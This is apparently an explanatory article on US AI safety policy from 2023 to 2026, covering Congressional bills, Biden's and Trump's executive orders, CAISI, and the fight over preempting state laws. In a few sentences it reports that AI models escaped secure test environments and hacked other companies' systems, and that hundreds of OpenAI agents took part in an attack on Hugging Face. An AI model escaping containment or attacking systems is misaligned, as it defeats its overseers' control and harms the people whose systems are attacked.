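# The dispute between Congress and the White House over AI safety rules in the United States

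## Who makes US AI safety policy, and what is in dispute

AI safety policy in the United States consists of the laws, executive orders and voluntary agreements meant to limit the harm advanced artificial intelligence could do. Since 2023, members of Congress from both parties have pressed for binding rules on the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. The second Trump administration, in office since 20 January 2025, has preferred voluntary commitments from those companies. By early December 2026, Congress had not agreed on a bill.

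On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). A day later, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing the leaders of Congress for a vote on their bill, which would require AI developers to take part in federal testing. The week before, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, had publicly expressed fears about the existential risks of their own products.

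Politicians on every side talk about "guardrails". The word can mean anything from a published safety plan to an outright ban, so it helps to check which limit the speaker means each time.

### The main terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators often use computing power as the measure instead. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Republican of California, and Lori Trahan, Democrat of Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It uses a threshold of 10^26 elementary arithmetic operations in training. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill from earlier that year had the same threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year.

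Superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans at most or all cognitive tasks, but not all politicians use the word the same way. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, describes it as AI that is smarter than any human and can operate independently beyond human control, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*. An AI that was smarter than any human but still obeyed its operators would not fit his description.

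Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can be brief and need not lead to catastrophe. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped secure test environments and hacked other companies' systems, as The Straits Times reports in *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who cite the hacking incidents as evidence of existential risk are inferring the possibility of a very large failure from small ones, and much of the argument is about whether that inference holds.

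Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a ceiling, which bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal one, or a floor, which overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force ("floor preemption").

### Who can do what

Congress makes federal law, and a bill can fail at several stages. It goes first to a committee, a small group of members responsible for one subject, whose chair decides whether to take it up. If the committee approves it, the chamber's leaders decide whether to hold a floor vote, a vote of the full House or Senate. In the Senate, a minority can filibuster, or refuse to let debate end, so most bills there need more than a bare majority. If both chambers pass the bill, the president can sign or veto it, and only very large majorities in both chambers can overturn a veto.

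Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, shows how long the early stages can take. The two senators introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Almost a year later they were still writing letters to get a vote. The Senate can pass a bill at once by unanimous consent if nobody objects. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try this on 16 September for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch", a means of shutting a system down. Kennedy thought that passing any other AI bill would be impossible before the November elections and probably for the rest of the year.

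Federal money also needs legislation. An earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. It would also have established the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the center's authorities would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them.

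Congress can take some actions without the president's signature. Its committees can hold hearings, demand documents and question witnesses under subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over evidence. In December 2026, for example, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy that could have let more powerful chips reach Beijing, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Members also write letters to companies, officials and their own leaders. A letter has no legal force, but it puts a demand on the record and is often all that a member who does not chair a committee can do.

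The president can act faster than Congress. He issues executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies, and directs those agencies day to day. He also negotiates with other countries and can threaten a veto long before a bill reaches him. In June 2026, Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models by executive order, without a vote in Congress. But the next president can revoke an order just as quickly.

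Control over agencies can also be informal. In November, PBS News carried an AP report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that people at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. The report relied on unnamed sources and raised concerns about the center's independence. Hawley had made a mild case for a statute in September, telling Roll Call in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted enough process around it to be sure it would continue.

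An AI safety law could limit the executive branch's power over AI companies as well as expand it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a cabinet secretary could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer sought an administrative hearing, and the developer could then go to federal court. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says in its summary of the bill that no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds by any other route.

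States also pass their own laws, and California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI safety. A president has no vote in a state legislature but can pressure its members. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the Utah bill with the 10^26 threshold. The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it did not pass the Senate.

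There is a legal dispute over whether the executive branch can do more than apply pressure. Trump's December 2025 order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The order is fairly consistent with his view on this point, because the task force has to ask judges to strike the laws down. Congress could override them by statute, which is why preemption appears in so many of the federal bills.

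### Three questions that politicians run together

Debates on AI safety in Washington usually mix three disagreements, and settling one does not settle the others. People disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction or a loss of control, whether government or the companies should address that risk, and whether federal or state law should apply.

Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who is retiring, told Roll Call that he did not accept Trump's use of the word "hoax" for warnings about AI destroying humanity. But he wanted the industry, not the government, to take the lead by starting "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out its own rules, with some consequence for companies that broke them. He thought Congress could write some of those rules into law afterwards. Vice President JD Vance also treated the risks of AI and the need for regulation as separate questions. He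 told reporters that there are "obviously risks to AI", and in the same answer said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like a Trojan horse.

People don't have to believe AI could cause human extinction to support a safety bill. The June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. A bad industrial accident could cause that much harm. A legislator who thinks talk of extinction is science fiction could still vote for the bill solely because they want companies to guard against a cyberattack on a hospital network.

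The proposed "guardrails" also differ on who would decide to stop a dangerous model, and the options are not limited to government and companies. Companies would control Kennedy's kill switch. A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also requires a kill switch but would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The June draft took a middle course by requiring large developers to hire private auditors licensed by CAISI.

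Usual allies disagree over whether federal law should override state law on AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft for its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, his group's main concerns. He still opposed it because it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said. His group later joined others in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), that asked for binding minimum federal standards that states would be free to exceed.

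Republicans also disagree with one another about federal preemption. Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, would leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still objects to a three-year freeze, saying at a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

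There are reasons to want a single national rule besides avoiding regulation. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the same panel that conflicting state requirements burden smaller businesses most, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. Obernolte and Trahan want both a single standard and mandatory audits. A bill that settles all three questions can lose supporters over any of them, and theirs has lost some safety advocates over preemption alone.

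### The camps

Party predicts a good deal about where a politician stands, and still leaves plenty of exceptions.

Most of the pressure for binding rules comes from Democrats, who differ over how far to go. Trahan wants audits, incident reports and published risk plans. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent testing and opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, has called for slower development. Sanders, who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, goes furthest. He would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and will hold the committee chairs from January.

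A smaller group of Republicans, most clearly Hawley, also wants binding rules. His bill with Blumenthal would bar any company that stayed out of the federal testing program from releasing an advanced system, and would fine it at least $1 million a day. Obernolte and Moran each have a bill with a Democrat.

The Republican leaders of the outgoing Congress have mostly sided with the president, but they differ on regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks the warnings about AI wiping out humanity are overstated and says the companies can police themselves. He also fears that a moratorium would give China the lead. Senate Majority Leader John Thune wants a "light touch" but says guardrails on frontier models make sense. He has been working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill that would require frontier developers to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight,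 as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (2026). The bill goes well beyond what Johnson has offered, which makes it hard to describe Thune as simply an opponent of regulation.

Trump dismisses the extinction warnings outright. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was his AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs a White House technology council, argues for as little regulation as possible on different grounds, saying that existing product-liability and fraud laws are largely enough for now. By contrast, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, have often pushed for more scrutiny, according to a Wall Street Journal report that appeared in the Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. The evidence for this split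 comes mostly from anonymous sources, but The Straits Times describes much the same conflict, also citing people familiar with the deliberations.

Reports suggest that the worried officials are concerned mostly about people misusing AI and about damage to particular systems, rather than about human extinction. Bessent reportedly fears that AI-led cyberattacks could wreak havoc on the banking system. Others in the White House have studied threats to water and power utilities and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Some officials also became alarmed about models slipping out of human control after the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part.

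The companies are also divided. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called in September for slower development, while Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta urged Trump to keep regulation light. Elon Musk publicly backed a slowdown after privately helping to talk Trump out of an industry-funded regulator. Some administration officials have complained to executives that building a consensus in the White House is hard when the industry cannot agree and its chief executives call the president directly.

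## 2023 to 2025: Biden's executive order and its repeal

### Congress in 2023 and 2024

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to regulate AI. His company had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, the previous November. He was testifying to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Hawley was the senior Republican. Kennedy, who would propose a kill switch three years later, asked Altman what rules he would make. Altman wanted a new federal agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take licences away. He also wanted safety standards with specific tests, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent audits to check that companies met them.

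The other witnesses disagreed about the agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, also wanted one, but Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Her approach works well if the danger comes from how a hospital or an employer uses a model, but a rule about uses comes too late if a model could help anyone who obtains it to build a weapon.

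In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for legislation. Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, would need a licence from an independent oversight body, which could also audit them. Companies would be liable in court for harm their models caused. Licensing would have let the government refuse a dangerous model before release, which a disclosure rule can't do. Critics usually objected that licensing would also protect companies already big enough to get through the application, including OpenAI. The senators never turned the framework into a licensing bill, and they built their 2025 bill around federal testing instead.

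Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate, wanted senators to learn about AI before they wrote laws. He held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, one of them on "doomsday scenarios". Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Altman came to the opening session. Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. His question didn't define that role, so those who agreed could have meant anything from a licensing agency to a research budget. Hawley objected to the meetings being closed.

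In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI innovation. On extreme risks, they asked committees to work out when a model should be evaluated before release, to define artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks), and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. These requests were reasonable, but a year after Altman's testimony the Senate's leaders had still not settled such basic questions.

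Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led the effort most narrowly focused on catastrophic risks. In April 2024, he and Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for putting the largest models under federal oversight. It dealt only with AI that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack, and left out bias, jobs and copyright. Romney, who was retiring, and the other senators introduced a bill in December, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

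In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a package of AI bills. One, from Cantwell, would have given the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's new testing body, a basis in law. Another, from Thune and Klobuchar, would have made companies certify that their highest-risk systems met federal standards. The House counterpart to Cantwell's bill was the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. According to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a later hearing, the committee passed the bill in 2024, and it would have authorised a similar testing center. None of these three bills became law.

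No general safety law followed, probably for several reasons. The most ambitious proposals existed mainly as outlines, while the bills that cleared committee dealt mostly with standards, research and voluntary testing. Several committees could claim jurisdiction over AI, and Schumer's roadmap left the work to all of them. The Commerce Committee voted little more than three months before the presidential election. The House was also still studying the subject, and its bipartisan task force, led by Obernolte and Lieu, delivered its 66 findings and 89 recommendations only in December 2024, according to the House Science Committee. Biden had already issued an executive order, which may have made a statute seem less urgent to Democrats, though that is hard to prove.

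Congress did legislate on narrower points. It put a provision on human control of nuclear launch decisions into the defence bill of December 2024. A measure against sexually explicit deepfakes that had been in the Commerce package became law in 2025. Deepfakes had identifiable victims and a remedy that both parties could accept, whereas a law on extreme risks would have had to restrain companies before anyone had been hurt.

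### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and much of it concerns discrimination, jobs, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Only a few paragraphs placed duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

A president can use an executive order to compel private companies only if an existing law gives him that power. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president steer industry for national defence and collect information from companies. He gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports under the act.

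The duty fell on companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
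- finding and exploiting software weaknesses for powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The legal definition included loss of control from the start, along with weapons and hacking. A model still met the definition if its company added safeguards for customers, because the definition was based on what the model could do without them.

Companies had to keep the government informed about three things. The first was their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy, and how the companies secured them. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the companies had done to reduce the dangers.

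The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for those tests. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, a model's influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication, but a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

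Biden's order defined the models it covered by the computing power used to train them, as later bills would. Until the commerce secretary set other conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller specialised model could still be dangerous.

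Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, including their location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its theoretical maximum speed was at least 10^20 operations per second and its machines had fast enough connections between them. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. Officials would therefore learn about the machines capable of such a training run as well as the run itself.

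Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and an existing national emergency over cyberattacks to cover foreign customers of American cloud companies. He told the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring the companies to report foreigners who rented their computers to train large AI models that could be used for hacking.

These duties applied to few companies. By outside estimates, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about a fifth of the computation needed to reach the 10^26 threshold, and no publicly known model exceeded it when Biden signed the order. The reporting section also set no standard that a model had to pass, so a company could report alarming test results and still release the model. The section gave the government warning, but it was considerably weaker than the revocable licence Altman had asked for.

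The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST at about the same time as the order, to take on much of the testing work that Biden had assigned to NIST. The order's text did not create the institute, although people often describe the two as one policy. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. Under Biden, companies had to report on their own tests of the largest models, but they could choose whether to let the government test them.

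The institute also had no basis in statute, which Cantwell's bill would have given it. In September 2024, Commerce officials proposed a detailed rule for regular reports that would have made the reporting duty lasting, but they had not made it final when Biden left office.

### The Republican case against the order

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, which it called dangerous. The party said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and promised instead AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. The platform did not discuss catastrophic risk or propose another way to address it.

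The charge about innovation is weak if it refers to the reporting duty, which required a few wealthy companies to send the government information about models they were already securing and testing. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump's advisers wrote later, makes the more careful complaint that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This complaint has some merit. Biden told agencies to fold NIST's AI risk guidance into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and then to take steps to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory. A company reading the order in 2023 could reasonably have expected binding rules to follow.

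The charge of ideology concerned other parts of the order. Biden wrote that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights, and that labour unions should help shape how employers use AI. Republicans were right that these were political commitments many of their voters did not share, but their objection did not apply to the clauses on biological weapons or software vulnerabilities. Repealing the whole order was the simplest way to remove the equity provisions, but it also removed the safety reporting.

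Some conservative critics also disputed the order's legal basis. Congress passed the Defense Production Act to get factories to make things the military needed, and the critics thought Biden was stretching it to supervise software research. The argument for using it was that the government can't ensure a supply of reliable AI for defence without knowing what companies are building. No court settled the point before Trump ended the order, so it is unclear whether a future president could use the act this way.

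Many Republicans added that safety rules help big companies at the expense of small ones. This is a strong argument against licensing, because applicants need lawyers and a long record of testing. It is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, since no start-up or graduate student could afford one.

### The reversal in 2025

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the federal code, traces the revocation to item (ggg) of section 2 of Executive Order 14148, one line in a long list of Biden actions that Trump cancelled together. The reporting duty had existed for less than fifteen months.

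Three days later, Trump signed a second order. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told three advisers to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and grant every available exemption until they had finished.

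The same order gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The word "safe" appears in the order only once, in the title of Biden's order, which Trump had revoked. The new order did not replace the reporting duty, and for the next six months the administration's policy on extreme risks was largely unknown.

Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February 2025 suggested one answer. He was addressing the AI Action Summit, a successor to the AI safety summit that Britain had hosted in 2023. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), a transcript, has him announcing that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. He made four main points:

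- American AI would remain the world's gold standard.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship.
- AI should create jobs for American workers.

Later in the speech he said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He argued that it belonged to countries that built power plants and chip factories.

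Adamson and Madhani (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, and the transcript supports this. Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and its data protection law, which he said left smaller firms with endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines. He said some companies had blocked European users. These are fair examples of expensive regulation, but they concern content and privacy, so they are poor evidence about the cost of testing a frontier model for its ability to help make a pathogen. According to Deseret News (2025), which cited Reuters, Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement.

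*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving opinion piece (Hodges, 2025), quotes Vance as saying that he did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window", but few people remembered that line. Gregory Allen, who runs AI work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told NPR's Shivaram (2025) that there was some reason to worry about overregulation. But he thought the administration was discarding useful safety work along with the excesses, and that China could use the opening to lead on AI safety. He was using the White House's favourite argument against it, since if the contest with China matters most, giving up influence over safety standards is also a disadvantage.

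On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Many people in the field had expected the administration to close the institute. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. Several of the tasks the statement set out for CAISI were similar to the old institute's. The center would make voluntary agreements with AI developers, test their models for risks to national security, and help write voluntary standards.

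CAISI's priorities also changed. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and examine foreign models for back doors and other hidden malicious behaviour. It would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. This is an unusual role for a testing laboratory, and lobbying against foreign rules on the companies it tests may make it harder for CAISI to persuade outsiders that its results are impartial.

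Observers disagreed about how much the name change mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission was continuing under the new name, with support from lawmakers in both parties and from industry. His employer, ARI, wants stronger safety rules and had no obvious reason to favour Lutnick. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece a month later that the change marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

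MacKenzie is right about the daily work, since testing by agreement continued, but Carvao is right about the priorities. The best evidence for his view is the phrase "demonstrable risks". People can already demonstrate that a model finds software flaws, but they can't demonstrate in advance that a future model will permanently escape human control, so a center that waits for demonstrations will tend to put that risk last.

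### Did the administration drop safety?

The Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, is the best evidence for judging the claim that the administration had abandoned AI safety. Most of it is about building faster, with fewer permit requirements for data centers, more electricity and more exports. The plan describes AI as too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at such an early stage. But some of the rest differs from what the Paris speech would lead a reader to expect.

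In the section of America's AI Action Plan on frontier models, the White House accepts that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was to evaluate models for these dangers in partnership with their developers, and agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers so that the government could keep up. This was partly because American models were ahead, so their dangers would show early what adversaries would soon have.

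The plan also acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposed a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping AI systems under human control) and robustness against attack. AI safety researchers had been asking for work on the same problems for years, but the plan's stated purpose was to give the military AI it could rely on when lives were at stake.

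The plan went further than Biden had on biology, which suggests that the administration had not given up on safety. Scientists can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and a supplier that doesn't check the customer or the sequence could ship part of a dangerous pathogen. Biden's order had made federal research money conditional on using suppliers that screened their orders, and allowed suppliers to attest that they did so. Trump's advisers wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screened orders and checked customers, and to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". They also wanted suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

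Most of the remaining safety measures were preparations for security problems. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a center for sharing information about AI security threats. Officials would add AI failures to the government's plans for responding to cyber incidents. Agencies would also help AI companies protect their work from spies and insiders.

The repeal of Biden's order mostly removed compulsory measures. Companies no longer had to tell the government about large training runs, big computing clusters or the results of their own tests, and the plan did not restore these requirements. The instruction to make AI guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure also ended with the order. The plan called for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to review investigations begun under Biden and to modify past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.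 This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's argument that existing law is largely enough, since existing law protects people only when someone enforces it. The plan also proposed limiting some federal funding to states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective, weeks after the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws.

Under the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations. Some of these deletions were symbolic. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

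| Subject | Under Biden's order | Under the 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs and computing clusters | Companies had to report them | No reporting duty |
| Companies' own safety tests | Companies had to share the results | Companies decide what to share |
| Government testing of frontier models | Voluntary, through the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary, through CAISI |
| DNA screening | A condition of federal research money, with attestation | The same condition, with proposed enforcement |
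| Loss of control | In the definition of a covered model, and partly in the reports | A research topic, mainly for military reliability |
| Bias and civil rights | A guiding principle of policy | Dropped in favour of "ideological neutrality" |

The administration kept the testing body and the focus on weapons and hacking, and it strengthened one biological safeguard on paper, so it did not drop safety altogether. A narrower and much stronger criticism is that it removed the only general federal duty on frontier developers to disclose what they were training and what their tests had found. The government could still test a model if the company agreed, but if the company refused, officials had lost their main way of getting information about it.

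The treatment of loss of control also changed more than the table shows. Under Biden, a model's ability to evade oversight could bring it under the order, and companies had to report tests for self-replication. CAISI's founding statement does not name the risk. The Action Plan addresses it through research on interpretability and control. That research could prove valuable, but funding it does not ensure that the government learns when a particular company has trained a model that deceives its testers.

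Advocates of safety rules had feared a much worse plan. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, published the day the plan came out, Bullock (2025) welcomed its sections on frontier risks. That welcome carries some weight because Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group that studies how law can reduce the risks of advanced AI. But the plan was a list of recommendations, and Bullock cautioned that its value would depend on what the president and the agencies did with it.

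Congress had a chance to make permanent the parts that both parties liked. The House Science Committee said the plan's proposals on evaluating AI matched both Lutnick's instructions to CAISI and the bill the committee had passed in 2024. In January 2026, while it considered legislation, the committee called Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who helped write the plan, to testify. CAISI was then in its third year, counting its time under the old name, and still existed only because two successive commerce secretaries had supported it.

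## The fight over overriding state AI laws

### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025, the Trump administration was removing federal duties on AI developers while states were adding their own. By that summer, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more were on the way, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Most dealt with things like deepfakes and robocalls and had little to do with extinction or loss of control.

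Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, floated a pause on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025, according to an AP report in the Daily Herald. House Republicans wrote a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill. Senate rules don't allow a filibuster against a budget bill, so it can pass by simple majority, but they exclude provisions that don't affect federal spending or revenue. Since a ban on state laws alone wouldn't qualify, senators changed it so that only states that backed off AI regulation could get certain federal subsidies, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

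The subsidies came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42 billion that pays states to extend internet access. The Senate text of 5 June added $500 million to the fund and would have required any state taking a share of the new money to refrain from regulating AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, insisted that a revised text still held the whole $42 billion "hostage", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. A governor who couldn't tell whether a court would apply the condition to the new money alone or to the whole fund had good reason to fear the latter.

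Supporters of the pause on state AI laws argued that a patchwork of state and local laws was slowing American companies in their competition with China. In the White House, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the pause. The pause was also the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

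The ban drew an unusual mix of opponents. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Inside Privacy reports that state legislators from all 50 states also objected. In the Senate, Josh Hawley said he would work with Democrats to remove the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the House bill, then said she hadn't known the ban was in it.

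Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had reason to object because her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. But exempted laws could not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so companies could still challenge them in court on that ground. Cantwell said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", IAPP reported.

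Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. She complained on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states," she said, as quoted in Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

The Senate voted 99–1 for the amendment before dawn on 1 July 2025. Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation* names Thom Tillis as the only senator against. The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, and once the deal had collapsed, its supporters had nothing to gain by losing a recorded vote. But the episode did show that a long pause with no federal rules in its place could not pass over the opposition of Republican governors.

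Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, to which lawmakers attach measures that might not pass alone. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way to include preemption, and Trump publicly called for one federal standard, either in the NDAA or in a separate bill. Members of both parties objected, and the negotiators left preemption out. The proposal never reached a vote, so Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, reasonably calls this attempt "even-less-successful" than the first.

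### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to do what he could against state AI laws without Congress, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order does not directly bind states, so Trump had to use agencies that could sue states, withhold money from them or claim that federal rules already overrode state laws.

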